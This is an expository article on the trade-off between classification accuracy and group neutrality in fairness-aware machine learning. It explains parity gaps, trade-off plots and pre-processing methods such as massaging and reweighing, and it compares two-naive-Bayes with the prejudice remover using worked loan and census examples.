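# Trade-offs between classification accuracy and group neutrality in discrimination-free learning

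## Neutrality, accuracy and how a trade-off plot is read

Discrimination-free learning is the part of machine learning that trains classifiers whose decisions do not depend on a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity. A classifier is a rule that takes facts about a person and returns a yes or a no, such as whether to grant a loan or offer an interview.

A classifier may need to be neutral between groups because its training data reflect past discrimination, or because the law forbids using group membership even when it would improve predictions. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give an example of each. The first is an employment bureau whose records come from companies that favoured white men for board positions. A model fitted to those records will keep favouring white men. The second is a bank that cannot observe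 whether a borrower's family would help with the mortgage. Ethnicity might serve as a stand-in and improve the bank's risk estimates, but using it is illegal. Similarly, men have more car accidents than women, but EU law has forbidden insurers to charge women less since December 2012.

Removing the dependence between a classifier's predictions and group membership usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and researchers compare methods by plotting accuracy against neutrality. Reading such a plot requires a few definitions.

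### Ten loan applicants

Suppose a lender has records of past borrowers, each containing features (income, savings, postcode, years in the current job), a label (whether the borrower repaid) and a protected attribute (group A or group B). A learning algorithm uses these records to fit a formula that turns features into a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for people more likely to repay. The lender then picks a threshold, say 0.5, and lends to every applicant who scores above it.

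Here are ten invented applicants. The repayment column is hindsight; a real lender would never find out about the people it turned away.

| Applicant | Group | Score | Repays? | Decision at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.92 | yes | accept |
| 2 | A | 0.81 | no | accept |
| 3 | A | 0.77 | yes | accept |
| 4 | A | 0.61 | yes | accept |
| 5 | A | 0.30 | no | reject |
| 6 | B | 0.72 | yes | accept |
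| 7 | B | 0.55 | yes | accept |
| 8 | B | 0.45 | no | reject |
| 9 | B | 0.24 | no | reject |
| 10 | B | 0.12 | no | reject |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that match the label. Only applicant 2 is a mistake, so accuracy is 90%.

AUC (area under the curve) is calculated from the scores and does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Five repayers and five non-repayers make 25 pairs. The repayer has the higher score in 21 of them, and the other four are pairs in which applicant 2, a non-repayer, outscores a repayer, so the AUC is 0.84. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

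The acceptance rate is the share of people who receive the favourable prediction. The parity gap is the difference between two groups' acceptance rates, so if the rate is 80% in group A and 40% in group B, the gap is 40 percentage points. Older papers call this gap discrimination or the Calders-Verwer score, and Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) call it the mean difference in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*. Neutrality means statistical independence between the predictions and the protected attribute. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, that holds exactly when the gap is zero. Since a gap of exactly zero is rare in practice, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) allow a tolerance δ in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, and require only that the gap be no larger than δ in either direction. Another measure in use is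 neutrality risk, which compares how often the prediction and the protected attribute agree with how often they disagree.

The lender could achieve neutrality by raising the cut-off for group A to 0.65 and lowering the one for group B to 0.40. It would then reject applicant 4, who would have repaid, and accept applicant 8, who will not. Both groups would have an acceptance rate of 60%, so the gap would be zero, but accuracy would drop to 70%. No other pair of cut-offs closes the gap with fewer errors. Lowering only group B's cut-off halves the gap to 20 points, with 80% accuracy.

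Neutrality constrains only rates. A company that hires from two groups at the same rate has a gap of zero, even if it chooses carefully from one group and carelessly from the other. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, uses this example to argue that the people hired carelessly will later look like evidence against their own group.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds instead, which requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates across groups. A classifier that got every case right would always satisfy equalized odds, but it would fail neutrality on the lender's table because three people in group A repay and only two in group B do.

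### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Deleting the protected attribute from the data tends not to prevent discrimination, because other features carry the same information. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, give the standard example of credit decisions. If a lender drops race but keeps address, and people of one race live mostly in one area, the model's decisions still depend on race. This is called the redlining effect, after the old practice of drawing red lines on a map around neighbourhoods where many minorities lived.

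Features that are less telling than an address can still identify a sensitive attribute when combined. In an example from *Classification*, visiting pinterest.com had a small correlation with being female in the United States. That one fact isn't enough to guess a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many such facts, and together they can identify sex quite well. Hardt and colleagues call these indirect routes to the attribute "redundant encodings".

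Deleting the protected attribute S from a model makes the decision Y independent of S *given the remaining features X*, so the decision no longer varies by group among people with identical features. Neutrality is the stronger condition that Y and S are independent without conditioning on X. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, illustrate the difference with the equations Y = X + ε₁ and S = X + ε₂, where the two ε terms are unrelated noise. Because Y and S both vary with X, knowing S reveals a good deal about Y when X is unknown, but adds nothing once X is known.

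How much deleting the protected attribute helps depends on the data. Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree, which sorts people through a sequence of simple questions, with and without the protected attribute. Their US census data covers 48,842 people, and the label is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men and women in the tree's predictions was 16.48% with sex among the features and 16.65% without it. On Dutch census data from 2001, where the label is whether someone has a prestigious occupation, deleting sex roughly halved the gap, from 34.91% to 17.92%, which is still large. On two further datasets the gap fell only slightly, from 11.09% to 9.32% for German credit records and from 40.14% to 38.07% for crime levels in US communities.

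In the US data, one of the remaining columns is the type of family relationship, and its values include "husband" and "wife". That column probably restores most of the information that the deletion removed, which makes the US result less surprising.

Other classifiers behave differently on much the same data. Kamishima and colleagues describe an earlier analysis in which Calders and Verwer used naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. The gap between men and women was 0.19 in the recorded incomes. In the predictions, it was about 0.34 with sex included as an input and 0.28 without it. Removing sex therefore narrowed the gap somewhat, but the predictions were still less neutral than the records.

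Deleting the protected attribute can even appear to widen the gap between groups. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MS&E 125, simulates 5,000 borrowers and compares a model that has the protected attribute with one that has only a proxy resembling a ZIP code. The gap in average predicted probability rises from 0.105 in the first model to 0.147 in the second. The persistence of the gap is good evidence of redlining, but the proxy-only model also lacks the variable for actual repayment ability, so the increase is not good evidence that deletion alone widens gaps.

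### Reading the plot

A trade-off plot puts the parity gap on the horizontal axis and accuracy (or AUC) on the vertical axis. Each point shows one trained classifier's results on held-out test data. The best corner is the top left, where accuracy is high and there is no gap. Some papers plot error instead of accuracy, which moves the best corner to the bottom left.

Take five invented classifiers:

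- P: accuracy 86%, gap 18 points
- Q: accuracy 84%, gap 9 points
- R: accuracy 83%, gap 12 points
- T: accuracy 80%, gap 2 points
- U: accuracy 79%, gap 6 points

P is high on the plot and far to the right, T is lower and almost at the left edge, and Q is between them. One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and neutrality and better on at least one. Q dominates R, and T dominates U, because the first in each pair is more accurate and has the smaller gap. Excluding R and U leaves P, Q and T. The choice among these three depends on how much accuracy a point of neutrality is worth, which cannot be determined from the plot.

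Kamiran and Calders, who call this relation strict dominance, use a signed gap, so a classifier that favours the disadvantaged group counts as less discriminatory than a neutral one. Sharma and colleagues use the absolute value, so a gap of −5 points is as bad as a gap of +5.

The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable accuracy and neutrality pairs that no other achievable pair dominates. None of the five methods compared dominates P, Q or T, but these three need not be on the frontier, because a sixth method might beat all of them. This is why Sharma and colleagues estimate the best achievable curve for a dataset and propose it as the standard for judging every method.

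In fact it is easy to beat some surviving points without any new method. Suppose the lender tosses a fair coin for each applicant and uses Q on heads and T on tails. On average its accuracy is 82% and its gap 5.5 points. A classifier with 81% accuracy and a gap of 6 points would survive against each of the five taken singly, and the coin toss dominates it. (Few lenders would care to explain this procedure to an applicant.)

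A classifier that rejects everyone needs no training and has a gap of exactly zero, so it is at the far left of every such plot. If 76% of people have the negative label, it is also 76% accurate. Any method near that point has achieved very little. Rejecting everyone is one example of how the acceptance rate alone can move a point around the plot.

Most methods do not produce a single point. They have a neutralization parameter, usually written λ or η, a number that sets how strongly the method penalises dependence on the protected attribute. In the formulation of Song and colleagues, training minimises the error in predicting the label *minus* λ times the error the same outputs would make as guesses at the protected attribute. Outputs that give the attribute away therefore cost more. A cruder version is enough to see the effect:

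cost = error rate + λ × parity gap

With λ at zero, P has the lowest objective value of the five, at 0.14. Q's objective is 0.16 + 0.09λ and P's is 0.14 + 0.18λ, so Q's is lower once λ passes about 0.22. T has the lowest value from about 0.57, and above 2 the lowest comes from rejecting everyone. R and U never have the lowest value, because for each of them another classifier has both a lower error and a smaller gap. Real training involves far more candidates, so as λ rises the chosen points lie close together and trace a curve from the upper right towards the lower left.

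Kamishima and colleagues, again using US census data, raised their parameter from 5 to 30, and the gap fell from 14.3 points to 1.0 while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 76.9%. About 76% of the people in that data have the low-income label, so the classifier at the end of that curve is nearly neutral but barely more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone.

Comparing two methods then means comparing two curves. If one curve lies above the other at every gap, its method is better. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how large a gap the user will tolerate, and a paper that reports each method at a single setting can make either one look better.

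### Where to intervene, and with what information

A designer can act before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by relabelling or reweighting some records, and then trains an ordinary learning algorithm on the result. In-processing changes the training procedure, typically by adding a penalty like the one above. Post-processing adjusts the finished model's outputs, as the lender did with its two cut-offs.

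According to *Classification*, in-processing can in principle give the best results, because the algorithm takes the neutrality requirement into account while optimising accuracy, but it needs access to the raw data and the training code, and a given technique often works only for certain kinds of model. Post-processing works on any model, including one bought from a vendor who will not explain it. The common objection is that post-processing openly treats people differently by group.

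That objection concerns whether the classifier may use the protected attribute when it makes a decision, which is a separate choice. An attribute-aware method uses the attribute both in training and at decision time, while an attribute-blind method uses it only in training, to measure and penalise how much predictions depend on it. Group-specific thresholds are attribute-aware because applying a group's cut-off requires knowing who belongs to that group.

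Kamiran and Calders prefer blind methods, partly because a company may be legally accountable for its decisions and partly because they find it contradictory to use the attribute to make decisions independent of it. American lenders have little choice, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act keeps protected attributes out of credit-scoring models, as Stanford MS&E 125 notes. The two cut-offs in the ten-applicant example would therefore be unlawful in the United States. The Act now puts less pressure on lenders to reduce the gap itself. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule that, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, removes the "effects test" from its credit regulation. Under the rule, the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, meaning unequal results from a rule that does not mention the group.

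A blind classifier has strictly less information than an aware one, so the best blind frontier can never lie above the best aware one. Kamiran and Calders therefore treat the aware optimum as a ceiling for their own blind methods. When an aware method beats a blind one on the same axes, some of its lead may come from the extra column of data rather than a better algorithm.

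## Relabelling and reweighting census data: the first theory of the trade-off

Before building any method, Kamiran and Calders worked out how much accuracy a classifier must lose to be neutral. Their study extends three 2009 papers that introduced two of its methods, massaging and reweighing. The main test case is US census data on 16,192 women and 32,650 men. The share with incomes above $50,000 is 19.45 percentage points higher among the men. Here, a classifier "accepts" a person when it predicts an income above $50,000.

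### A straight line between accuracy and the gap

A perfect classifier, whose every prediction matches the recorded label, has a parity gap of 19.45 points, because that is the gap in the labels. Any classifier with a smaller gap must misclassify someone, and Kamiran and Calders proved the minimum number of errors needed to reach a given gap.

Four kinds of error are possible. Rejecting a high-earning woman or accepting a low-earning man reduces accuracy and also widens the gap, so the best classifier does neither. It can only accept low-earning women or reject high-earning men. Suppose there are w women and m men among n people. Each error costs 1/n of accuracy. Accepting one more woman raises the women's acceptance rate by 1/w, while rejecting one more man lowers the men's rate by 1/m. There are fewer women than men, so an error about a woman closes more of the gap, and the cheapest plan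 puts every error in the smaller group:

accuracy lost = min(w, m)/n × gap removed

For the census data, the slope is 16,192/48,842, or about 0.33. Removing the whole gap means accepting about 3,150 women with low incomes, which lowers accuracy by 6.4 percentage points.

It also raises the overall acceptance rate from about 24% to 30%. A university with a fixed number of places can't do that, and Kamiran and Calders assume that the overall rate should stay close to the one in the data. Every extra woman accepted then requires one man rejected. A swap of this kind makes two errors and closes 1/w + 1/m of the gap, so the formula becomes:

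accuracy lost = 2 × (w/n) × (m/n) × gap removed

The slope is now 0.44. Closing the gap takes about 2,105 swaps and costs 8.6 points.

Both slopes are steepest when the groups are the same size, with half a point of accuracy lost for each point of gap removed. If the smaller group is 5% of the population, the slopes are only 0.05 and 0.095. So a large part of the accuracy loss depends on the relative sizes of the groups in the data, whatever algorithm is used.

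The loss of accuracy is also measured against the recorded labels. If those labels came from biased decisions, a classifier may lose nothing by disagreeing with them. Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is debatable in that case. They still use it as their measure because any alternative would require guessing which labels are wrong, and that guess would favour methods built on the same assumption.

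Real classifiers already make mistakes, so changing a prediction sometimes corrects one. If we randomly flip some predictions within each group for a classifier with accuracy acc, each flip makes a correct prediction wrong with probability acc and a wrong one correct with probability 1 − acc. On average, each flip therefore reduces the number of correct predictions by acc − (1 − acc), or 2acc − 1. The number of flips needed follows from the same counting argument as before, with the classifier's own predictions in place of the labels, so both slopes are multiplied by 2acc − 1. This multiplier is 0.72 for a classifier that is 86% accurate and zero for one that is right half the time, because random flips then correct as many predictions as they make wrong, on average.

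The proof assumes that whether a prediction is flipped is independent of whether it was right. This is doubtful for the census data, where the flips that lose the least accuracy all fall on women with a low-income prediction. Only about 11% of the women have high incomes, so those predictions are probably right more often than the classifier's average, and flipping them would lower accuracy somewhat more than the formula gives.

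### Why scores bend the line

Kamiran and Calders remark that the linear trade-off could be seen as bad news, because each further point of discrimination removed loses the same amount of accuracy. But a designer who has the classifier's scores can use them to choose which predictions to change.

If the scores are accurate probabilities, accepting a person with a score of 0.49, whom the classifier would otherwise reject, adds 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 errors on average. Accepting a person with a score of 0.10 adds 0.8. Changing the least certain cases first therefore closes the first points of the gap with almost no added errors, but each further point adds more as the borderline cases run out. In practice, this means giving each group its own cut-off and moving the two cut-offs gradually. The trade-off then follows a curve that lies above the straight line.

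Kamiran and Calders did not prove this. They plotted the curves for the census data with a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a person's label from the most similar people in the training data. The score-based versions did considerably better than random flipping with all three. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley later proved in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017) that changing the least certain cases in each group is optimal. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban proved in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) that the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the permitted gap, so each further reduction of the same size in the gap adds more error than the one before.

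### An optimum its authors would not use

Flipping predictions by group and giving each group its own cut-off both require the sensitive attribute at prediction time, so the theoretical optimum breaks Kamiran and Calders's own rule that a classifier should ideally not use it. Their practical methods use the attribute only to adjust the training data. An ordinary learning algorithm then produces a classifier that can run without the attribute.

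Lipton and colleagues later argued that using sex in training but not in prediction causes harm of its own. They simulated 2,000 job applicants whose past hiring had depended only on work experience. The women had less experience on average and longer hair. A method that used sex only in training nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost their offers because their hair was short, and some long-haired men gained offers.

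Something similar to this contrived example happened with real applications to a master's programme. Lipton and colleagues took records of about 9,000 students and relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected, to imitate past discrimination. The blind method then turned 43 predicted admissions in the test data into rejections. Five of those were women whose other features resembled the men's. Both experiments used a constraint during training rather than cleaned data, but any blind classifier that must treat two groups differently has the same difficulty, because it has to rely on features that correlate with group membership, and these are misleading for some people.

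### Three ways to clean ten records

Kamiran and Calders explain their methods with an example of ten job applicants, five men and five women. A naive Bayes classifier gives each applicant a score, which estimates the probability of being hired, and the reweighing method gives each applicant a weight.

| Applicant | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Hired? | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
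| M1 | native | high school | board | yes | 98% | 0.75 |
| M2 | native | university | board | yes | 89% | 0.75 |
| M3 | native | high school | board | yes | 98% | 0.75 |
| M4 | non-native | high school | healthcare | yes | 69% | 0.75 |
| M5 | non-native | university | healthcare | no | 30% | 2 |
| F1 | non-native | university | education | no | 2% | 0.67 |
| F2 | native | high school | education | no | 40% | 0.67 |
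| F3 | native | none | healthcare | yes | 76% | 1.5 |
| F4 | non-native | university | education | no | 2% | 0.67 |
| F5 | native | high school | board | yes | 93% | 1.5 |

Four of the five men were hired and two of the five women, so the gap is 40 points.

**Massaging** changes the training labels. It ranks the rejected women from the highest score down (F2, then F1 and F4) and the hired men from the lowest score up (M4, M2, then M1 and M3). The number of pairs to change is the gap times the number of women times the number of men, divided by the total number of people, which gives 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. So F2 becomes "hired" and M4 becomes "not hired". Each group now has three positive labels, and the total is still six. This is the same swap as in the theorem, applied to the training labels instead of the predictions. Starting with borderline cases is meant to reduce accuracy as little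 as possible.

**Reweighing** keeps every label but gives each record a weight. The weight is the share of records that would have that sex and label if the two were independent, divided by the actual share. Half the applicants are women and 60% of applicants were hired, so under independence 30% of the records would be hired women. The actual share is 20%, so the two hired women, F3 and F5, each get a weight of 30/20 = 1.5. The one rejected man gets a weight of 2, because under independence there would be two rejected men. In the weighted data, the two hired women count as three people, and so do the four hired men. The learning algorithm then adds up weights where it would otherwise count records.

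**Preferential sampling** is for algorithms that can't take weights. It duplicates and deletes records to reach the same targets of three hired and two rejected in each group. It chooses records near the borderline, because Kamiran and Calders expect discrimination to have decided those cases most often. For the ten applicants, it would delete F2 and M4, the same two that massaging relabels. It would duplicate F3, the lowest-scoring hired woman, and M5, the only rejected man. A simpler variant, uniform sampling, draws records at random within each of the four combinations of sex and label.

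Kamiran and Calders call massaging "rather intrusive", and it does falsify the data by labelling F2 as hired when she was not. Preferential sampling avoids the false label but removes her from the data altogether.

### What happened on the census data

The experiments combined five pre-processing variants with five learning algorithms. Kamiran and Calders split the data into ten parts, cleaned nine of them, trained on those, and tested on the tenth, rotating until every part had been the test set. They never cleaned the test data, so a method could not look accurate by agreeing with labels it had changed.

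With a decision tree, preferential sampling cut the gap by 13.16 points, from 16.48 to 3.32, while accuracy fell by 1.75 points, from 86.05% to 84.3%. Randomly flipping the same tree's predictions to get the same reduction would lower accuracy by about 3.1 points (0.72 × 0.33 × 13.16), or by 4.2 points with the acceptance rate held fixed. Preferential sampling therefore lost little more than half of the 3.1 points that the linear formula predicts. With nearly 49,000 test predictions, the difference is much too large to be sampling error.

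Kamiran and Calders report this result from a run in which sex was available at decision time, so it is not a clean test of a blind method, though they say the blind runs gave very similar results. In one blind run, using a nearest-neighbour classifier with seven neighbours, preferential sampling reduced the gap from 17.93 points to 0.11, with what they describe as a modest loss of accuracy.

The original tree was only about ten points more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, so the 1.75 points lost through preferential sampling were roughly a sixth of its advantage.

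On the plot of all the combinations, massaging and preferential sampling were in the top left, and reweighing and uniform sampling did less well. Nearly every combination dominated the baseline, which was to delete sex and then, one at a time, the features most correlated with it. That baseline is weak, since deleting a feature discards its information about income as well as about sex. The methods also reduced the gap considerably on the Dutch census and the US crime data, with little loss of accuracy.

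The choice of learning algorithm also mattered. Kamiran and Calders massaged the data and trained nearest-neighbour classifiers on it, using between 1 and 19 neighbours. Accuracy and the gap both rose with the number of neighbours. Using more neighbours makes a classifier more stable, meaning less sensitive to a few changed records, so it averages away the corrected labels along with the noise in its training data. Kamiran and Calders therefore recommend an unstable classifier, such as a decision tree, when a small gap is the priority.

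They always cleaned the training data completely, so each combination is a single point on the plot rather than a curve. A user willing to tolerate a gap of 8 points can't tell from these results which method would be best.

### Why a gap survives in the predictions

The tree trained on cleaned data still had a gap of 3.32 points. Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) report a similar result for reweighing on the census data in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*. The weights reduced the gap in the training data from 0.195 to exactly zero. The predictions of a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning features into a probability, moved closer to neutrality across the range of cut-offs but didn't reach it at all of them. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative cases, stayed comparable. Another pre-processing method in the benchmark, learned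 fair representations, closed the gap in German credit records, but did so by labelling all 1,000 applicants as good risks.

Cleaning the labels does not change the people to whom the classifier is later applied. If longer working hours predict a higher income and men work longer hours on average, a model trained on balanced labels will still use hours and therefore accept more men. Zeng and colleagues make this point in general terms and then work out which training proportions would give the best classifier for a chosen gap. Weighting a group's positive records by 1 − H and its negative records by H makes an ordinary algorithm behave as if the group's cut-off were H instead of 0.5.

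Kamiran and Calders's weights are a special case. For a classifier that has sex as an input, their weights on the census data amount to a cut-off of about 0.58 for men and 0.28 for women. These cut-offs depend only on how many men and women have high incomes, not on how many people have scores near the cut-offs, so the acceptance rates need not be equal. Zeng and colleagues instead resample the data, train a classifier, measure the gap in its predictions and adjust the sampling proportions, repeating these steps until the gap reaches the target.

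Relabelling can be improved in a similar way. *FairRR* (Zeng, Ward and Cheng, 2024) flips labels at random instead of choosing borderline cases. If a fifth of the positive labels in the favoured group become negative, a person in that group whose true probability of a positive label was p now has a probability of 0.8p. This is above one half only when p is above 0.625, so an algorithm trained on the altered labels applies a stricter cut-off to that group. Flipping negative labels in the other group makes its cut-off more lenient. With the right flipping probabilities, the result is the most accurate classifier for the permitted gap. However, this classifier needs the protected attribute at decision time, which Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid.

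In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) examined who is made worse off by reweighing. They simulated a medical screening problem 3,000 times, with accurate labels and a condition affecting 7–14% of each group, and trained six kinds of classifier. With logistic regression, reweighing roughly halved the gap, for instance from 4.1 to 2.1 points. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier, so a trade-off plot would make reweighing look like an improvement with no downside.

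However, when the group with more cases was a 20% minority, reweighing raised the share of its cases that the logistic regression missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. About three quarters of the apparent progress towards equal miss rates came from missing more cases in the minority. Reweighing pulls each group's predicted risk towards the overall average. A large group largely determines that average, so its predicted risk barely changes, while a small group's can change a lot.

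Whether that is harmful depends on how accurate the labels are. Ionescu and colleagues note that if doctors under-diagnose a minority, its recorded rate of illness will be too low, and the same weights will raise its predicted risk and may partly correct the error.

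## Calders and Verwer's naive Bayes against the prejudice remover

Kamiran and Calders's methods left a gap between groups partly because they never checked the finished classifier's decisions. Calders and Verwer checked them in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010), and kept adjusting the classifier until the gap in its decisions was zero. The paper later won a prize, according to TU Delft's *Test of Time Award for CYS paper* (2020). In 2012, Kamishima and colleagues introduced the prejudice remover, which added a training penalty on dependence between predictions and the protected attribute. It was more sophisticated than Calders and Verwer's method, but its decisions were less neutral, and Kamishima and colleagues published an explanation for this in 2017.

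### Two models and a table of counts

A naive Bayes classifier counts how common each feature value is among people with a positive label and among people with a negative one. It multiplies these shares together, as though the features were unrelated within each class. *Introducing Positive Discrimination in Predictive Models* (Verwer and Calders, 2013) gives an example with 100 people, 30 of whom have high incomes. A third of those 30 are women, and a third have a high-school education. Among the other 70, the shares are 43% and 57%. For a woman with a high-school education, the classifier compares 0.3 × 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.033 with 0.7 × 0.43 × 0.57 = 0.172. Her probability of a high income is 0.033 / (0.033 + 0.172), or 16%, so the classifier predicts a low income.

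The first factor in each product (0.3 or 0.7) is the prior, the share of people with that label before the classifier uses any features. The two-naive-Bayes method works by changing the priors.

On US census data, deleting sex also did little to narrow the gap, even after Verwer and Calders had merged the value "wife" into "husband", so the family-relationship column can't be the only feature that reveals sex. They tried three remedies. One keeps a single model and gives each group its own cut-off. Another adds a hidden variable for the label each person would have had without discrimination, and estimates it by alternately guessing the hidden labels and refitting the model. This performed poorly, and later rounds often worsened both accuracy and the gap. The third, two-naive-Bayes, trains one model on the men's records and another on the women's, and it gave the best results.

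Separate training is meant to deal with redlining. In a joint model, a job held mostly by women counts against anyone who has it, partly because the women in the data earn less. A model trained only on women can't learn that association. But the women's prior for a high income is lower than the men's, so the two models together still favour men.

The final step changes the priors. In the training data, 1,179 of 10,771 women and 6,662 of 21,790 men have high incomes. The procedure, as Kamishima and colleagues set it out, runs as follows:

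1. Classify everyone in the training data and calculate the gap in the decisions. Stop if men no longer have the higher acceptance rate.
2. If the classifier accepts fewer people than have the positive label, move some women from the low-income count to the high-income count. The number is 1% of the low-income men, which is about 151 at the start.
3. Otherwise, move some men from the high-income count to the low-income count. The number is 1% of the high-income women, or about 12.
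4. Recalculate the priors from the new counts and return to step 1.

Two-naive-Bayes leaves the records unchanged. One pass through step 2 raises the women's prior from 10.9% to 12.3%, which has the same effect as lowering their threshold slightly. The method is therefore a form of group-specific thresholding, which makes it attribute-aware. Choosing between steps 2 and 3 keeps the overall acceptance rate close to the rate in the data.

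Verwer and Calders call this positive discrimination and warn that some countries forbid it. They report that, among people in the test data with high incomes, the unadjusted classifier wrongly rejected 54% of the women and 32% of the men. Closing the gap by using one model with two cut-offs changed those rates to 17% of the women and 54% of the men. They argue that the true imbalance is smaller because the labels are biased. If discrimination had occurred at random and accounted for the whole difference in recorded incomes, the rates would be 53% for women and 54% for men. That is a strong assumption, and the census data can't confirm it.

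### A penalty on mutual information

The prejudice remover starts from logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted total into a probability. Kamishima and colleagues fit a separate set of weights for each group and minimise

−L + η × R + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights)

L is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives high probabilities to the recorded labels. R is the penalty for dependence, and η is the neutralization parameter. The last term is a standard way to stop the weights from fitting noise.

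R is an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing (here a person's group) reduces uncertainty about another (the predicted label). It is a sum over every person i and both labels y:

R = Σᵢ Σ_y P(y | xᵢ, sᵢ) × ln[ P(y | sᵢ) / P(y) ]

Here P(y | xᵢ, sᵢ) is the model's probability of label y for a person with features xᵢ in group sᵢ. P(y | sᵢ) is the average of those probabilities over that person's group, and P(y) is the average over everyone. If the two groups have the same average, every logarithm is ln 1 = 0, so the penalty is zero. The ten loan applicants had average scores of 0.682 in group A and 0.416 in group B, which gives a penalty of about 0.036 per person.

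On 16,281 US census records, two-naive-Bayes was 81.3% accurate with a gap of −0.2 points. It dominated the prejudice remover at η = 15, where the latter was 80.1% accurate with a gap of 5.0 points, and at η = 30, the nearly neutral end of its curve. At η = 5 the prejudice remover was more accurate, so it was not dominated. But using plain logistic regression for a random three-quarters of people and two-naive-Bayes for the rest would give almost exactly the same accuracy and gap.

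Kamishima and colleagues conceded that their prejudice remover was less efficient at removing prejudice than two-naive-Bayes, but claimed that it preserved distinctions between individuals. Two-naive-Bayes raises everyone in the disadvantaged group equally, whatever their ability to repay a loan. A penalty applied during training can instead shift weight away from the features that depend on group membership.

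Their evidence for this comes from an artificial dataset with two equally useful features, only one of which depended on the group. Without the penalty, both features had weights of about 11.3. At η = 150, the group-related feature's weight was only about 4% smaller in absolute size than the other feature's (53.0 against 55.3 in one group, 54.1 against 56.1 in the other). The constant terms changed far more, from almost zero to 53.6, with opposite signs in the two groups. This nearly cancels the average difference between the groups in the group-related feature. So in this test, the prejudice remover mostly shifted each group's scores by a constant, much as two-naive-Bayes does.

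### Neutral in the model, unequal in practice

The 2017 paper (in print 2018) distinguishes two kinds of independence. A classifier has model-based independence if its labels would be unrelated to group membership if the model were correct and each label were drawn at random using the model's probabilities. It has actual independence if its decisions about real people are unrelated to group membership. The two-naive-Bayes loop tests for actual independence each time it recalculates the gap. Kamishima and colleagues gave two reasons why a classifier can have model-based independence without actual independence.

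One problem is that naive Bayes wrongly assumes that features are unrelated within each class. The simplest way to neutralise a pair of naive Bayes models is to give both groups the same prior. If the assumption held, equal priors would give both groups the same average probability of a positive label. On Dutch census data, however, Kamishima and colleagues found a gap of 34.6 points with equal priors, compared with 15.9 for an ordinary naive Bayes classifier that left out sex.

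This problem does not affect the prejudice remover in the same way, because its penalty averages predictions over the real people in the data. Its remaining gap must come mainly from the other cause, which is that the penalty uses probabilities while decisions are yes or no. A lender must either approve or reject an applicant with a score of 0.61. The ten applicants' average scores differ by 27 points between the groups, but their acceptance rates differ by 40. The mutual information between decision and group is 0.086, more than twice the value the penalty would give for the scores.

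Kamishima and colleagues isolated this effect with an example in which the model is exactly right. There is one yes-or-no feature, X, and a share p of each group has a positive label, so label and group are independent. Among people with positive labels, X is "yes" for 50% of the protected group and 40% of everyone else. Among people with negative labels, it is "yes" for 20% and 30%. At p = 0.4 the numbers work out like this:

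| Group | X | Share of the group | Probability of a positive label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | yes | 32% | 0.63 | accept |
| Protected | no | 68% | 0.29 | reject |
| Other | yes | 34% | 0.47 | reject |
| Other | no | 66% | 0.36 | reject |

The average probability is 0.4 in both groups, so a penalty on mutual information would be zero. Yet the classifier accepts 32% of the protected group and nobody else. At p = 0.6 the advantage reverses, with 38% of the protected group accepted and 100% of the others. The decisions are neutral only when p is exactly 0.5, or so high or low that everyone gets the same decision. This happens because X is more informative about the protected group. That group's probabilities are therefore more spread out around the same average, so different shares of the two groups are above the cut-off.

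*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that the gap between groups in average probability can differ from the gap in decisions by nearly 100 percentage points. If everyone in one group scores just above 0.5 and everyone in the other just below, the averages are nearly equal, but one group receives only positive decisions and the other only negative ones. If both groups score well above 0.5 but at different levels, the averages differ even though everyone receives the same decision. No fixed rescaling of the penalty can correct both cases.

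Researchers still penalise average scores because it makes training easier. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026) does this but warns that a smaller penalty need not mean a smaller gap in decisions. One compromise is to pass the scores through a steep S-shaped curve, which moves most of them close to a yes or no. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) gives conditions under which a small penalty on these transformed scores guarantees a small gap. But a very steep curve is nearly flat almost everywhere, which makes training harder because training algorithms follow the slope.

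### Penalising and adjusting the decisions themselves

To test their explanation, Kamishima and colleagues changed the prejudice remover's penalty to use the share of people accepted in each group instead of the average probability. This small change to the formula makes training harder, because a slight change in a weight usually alters nobody's decision and so leaves the penalty the same. With no slope to follow, they had to use a slower search procedure that doesn't need one.

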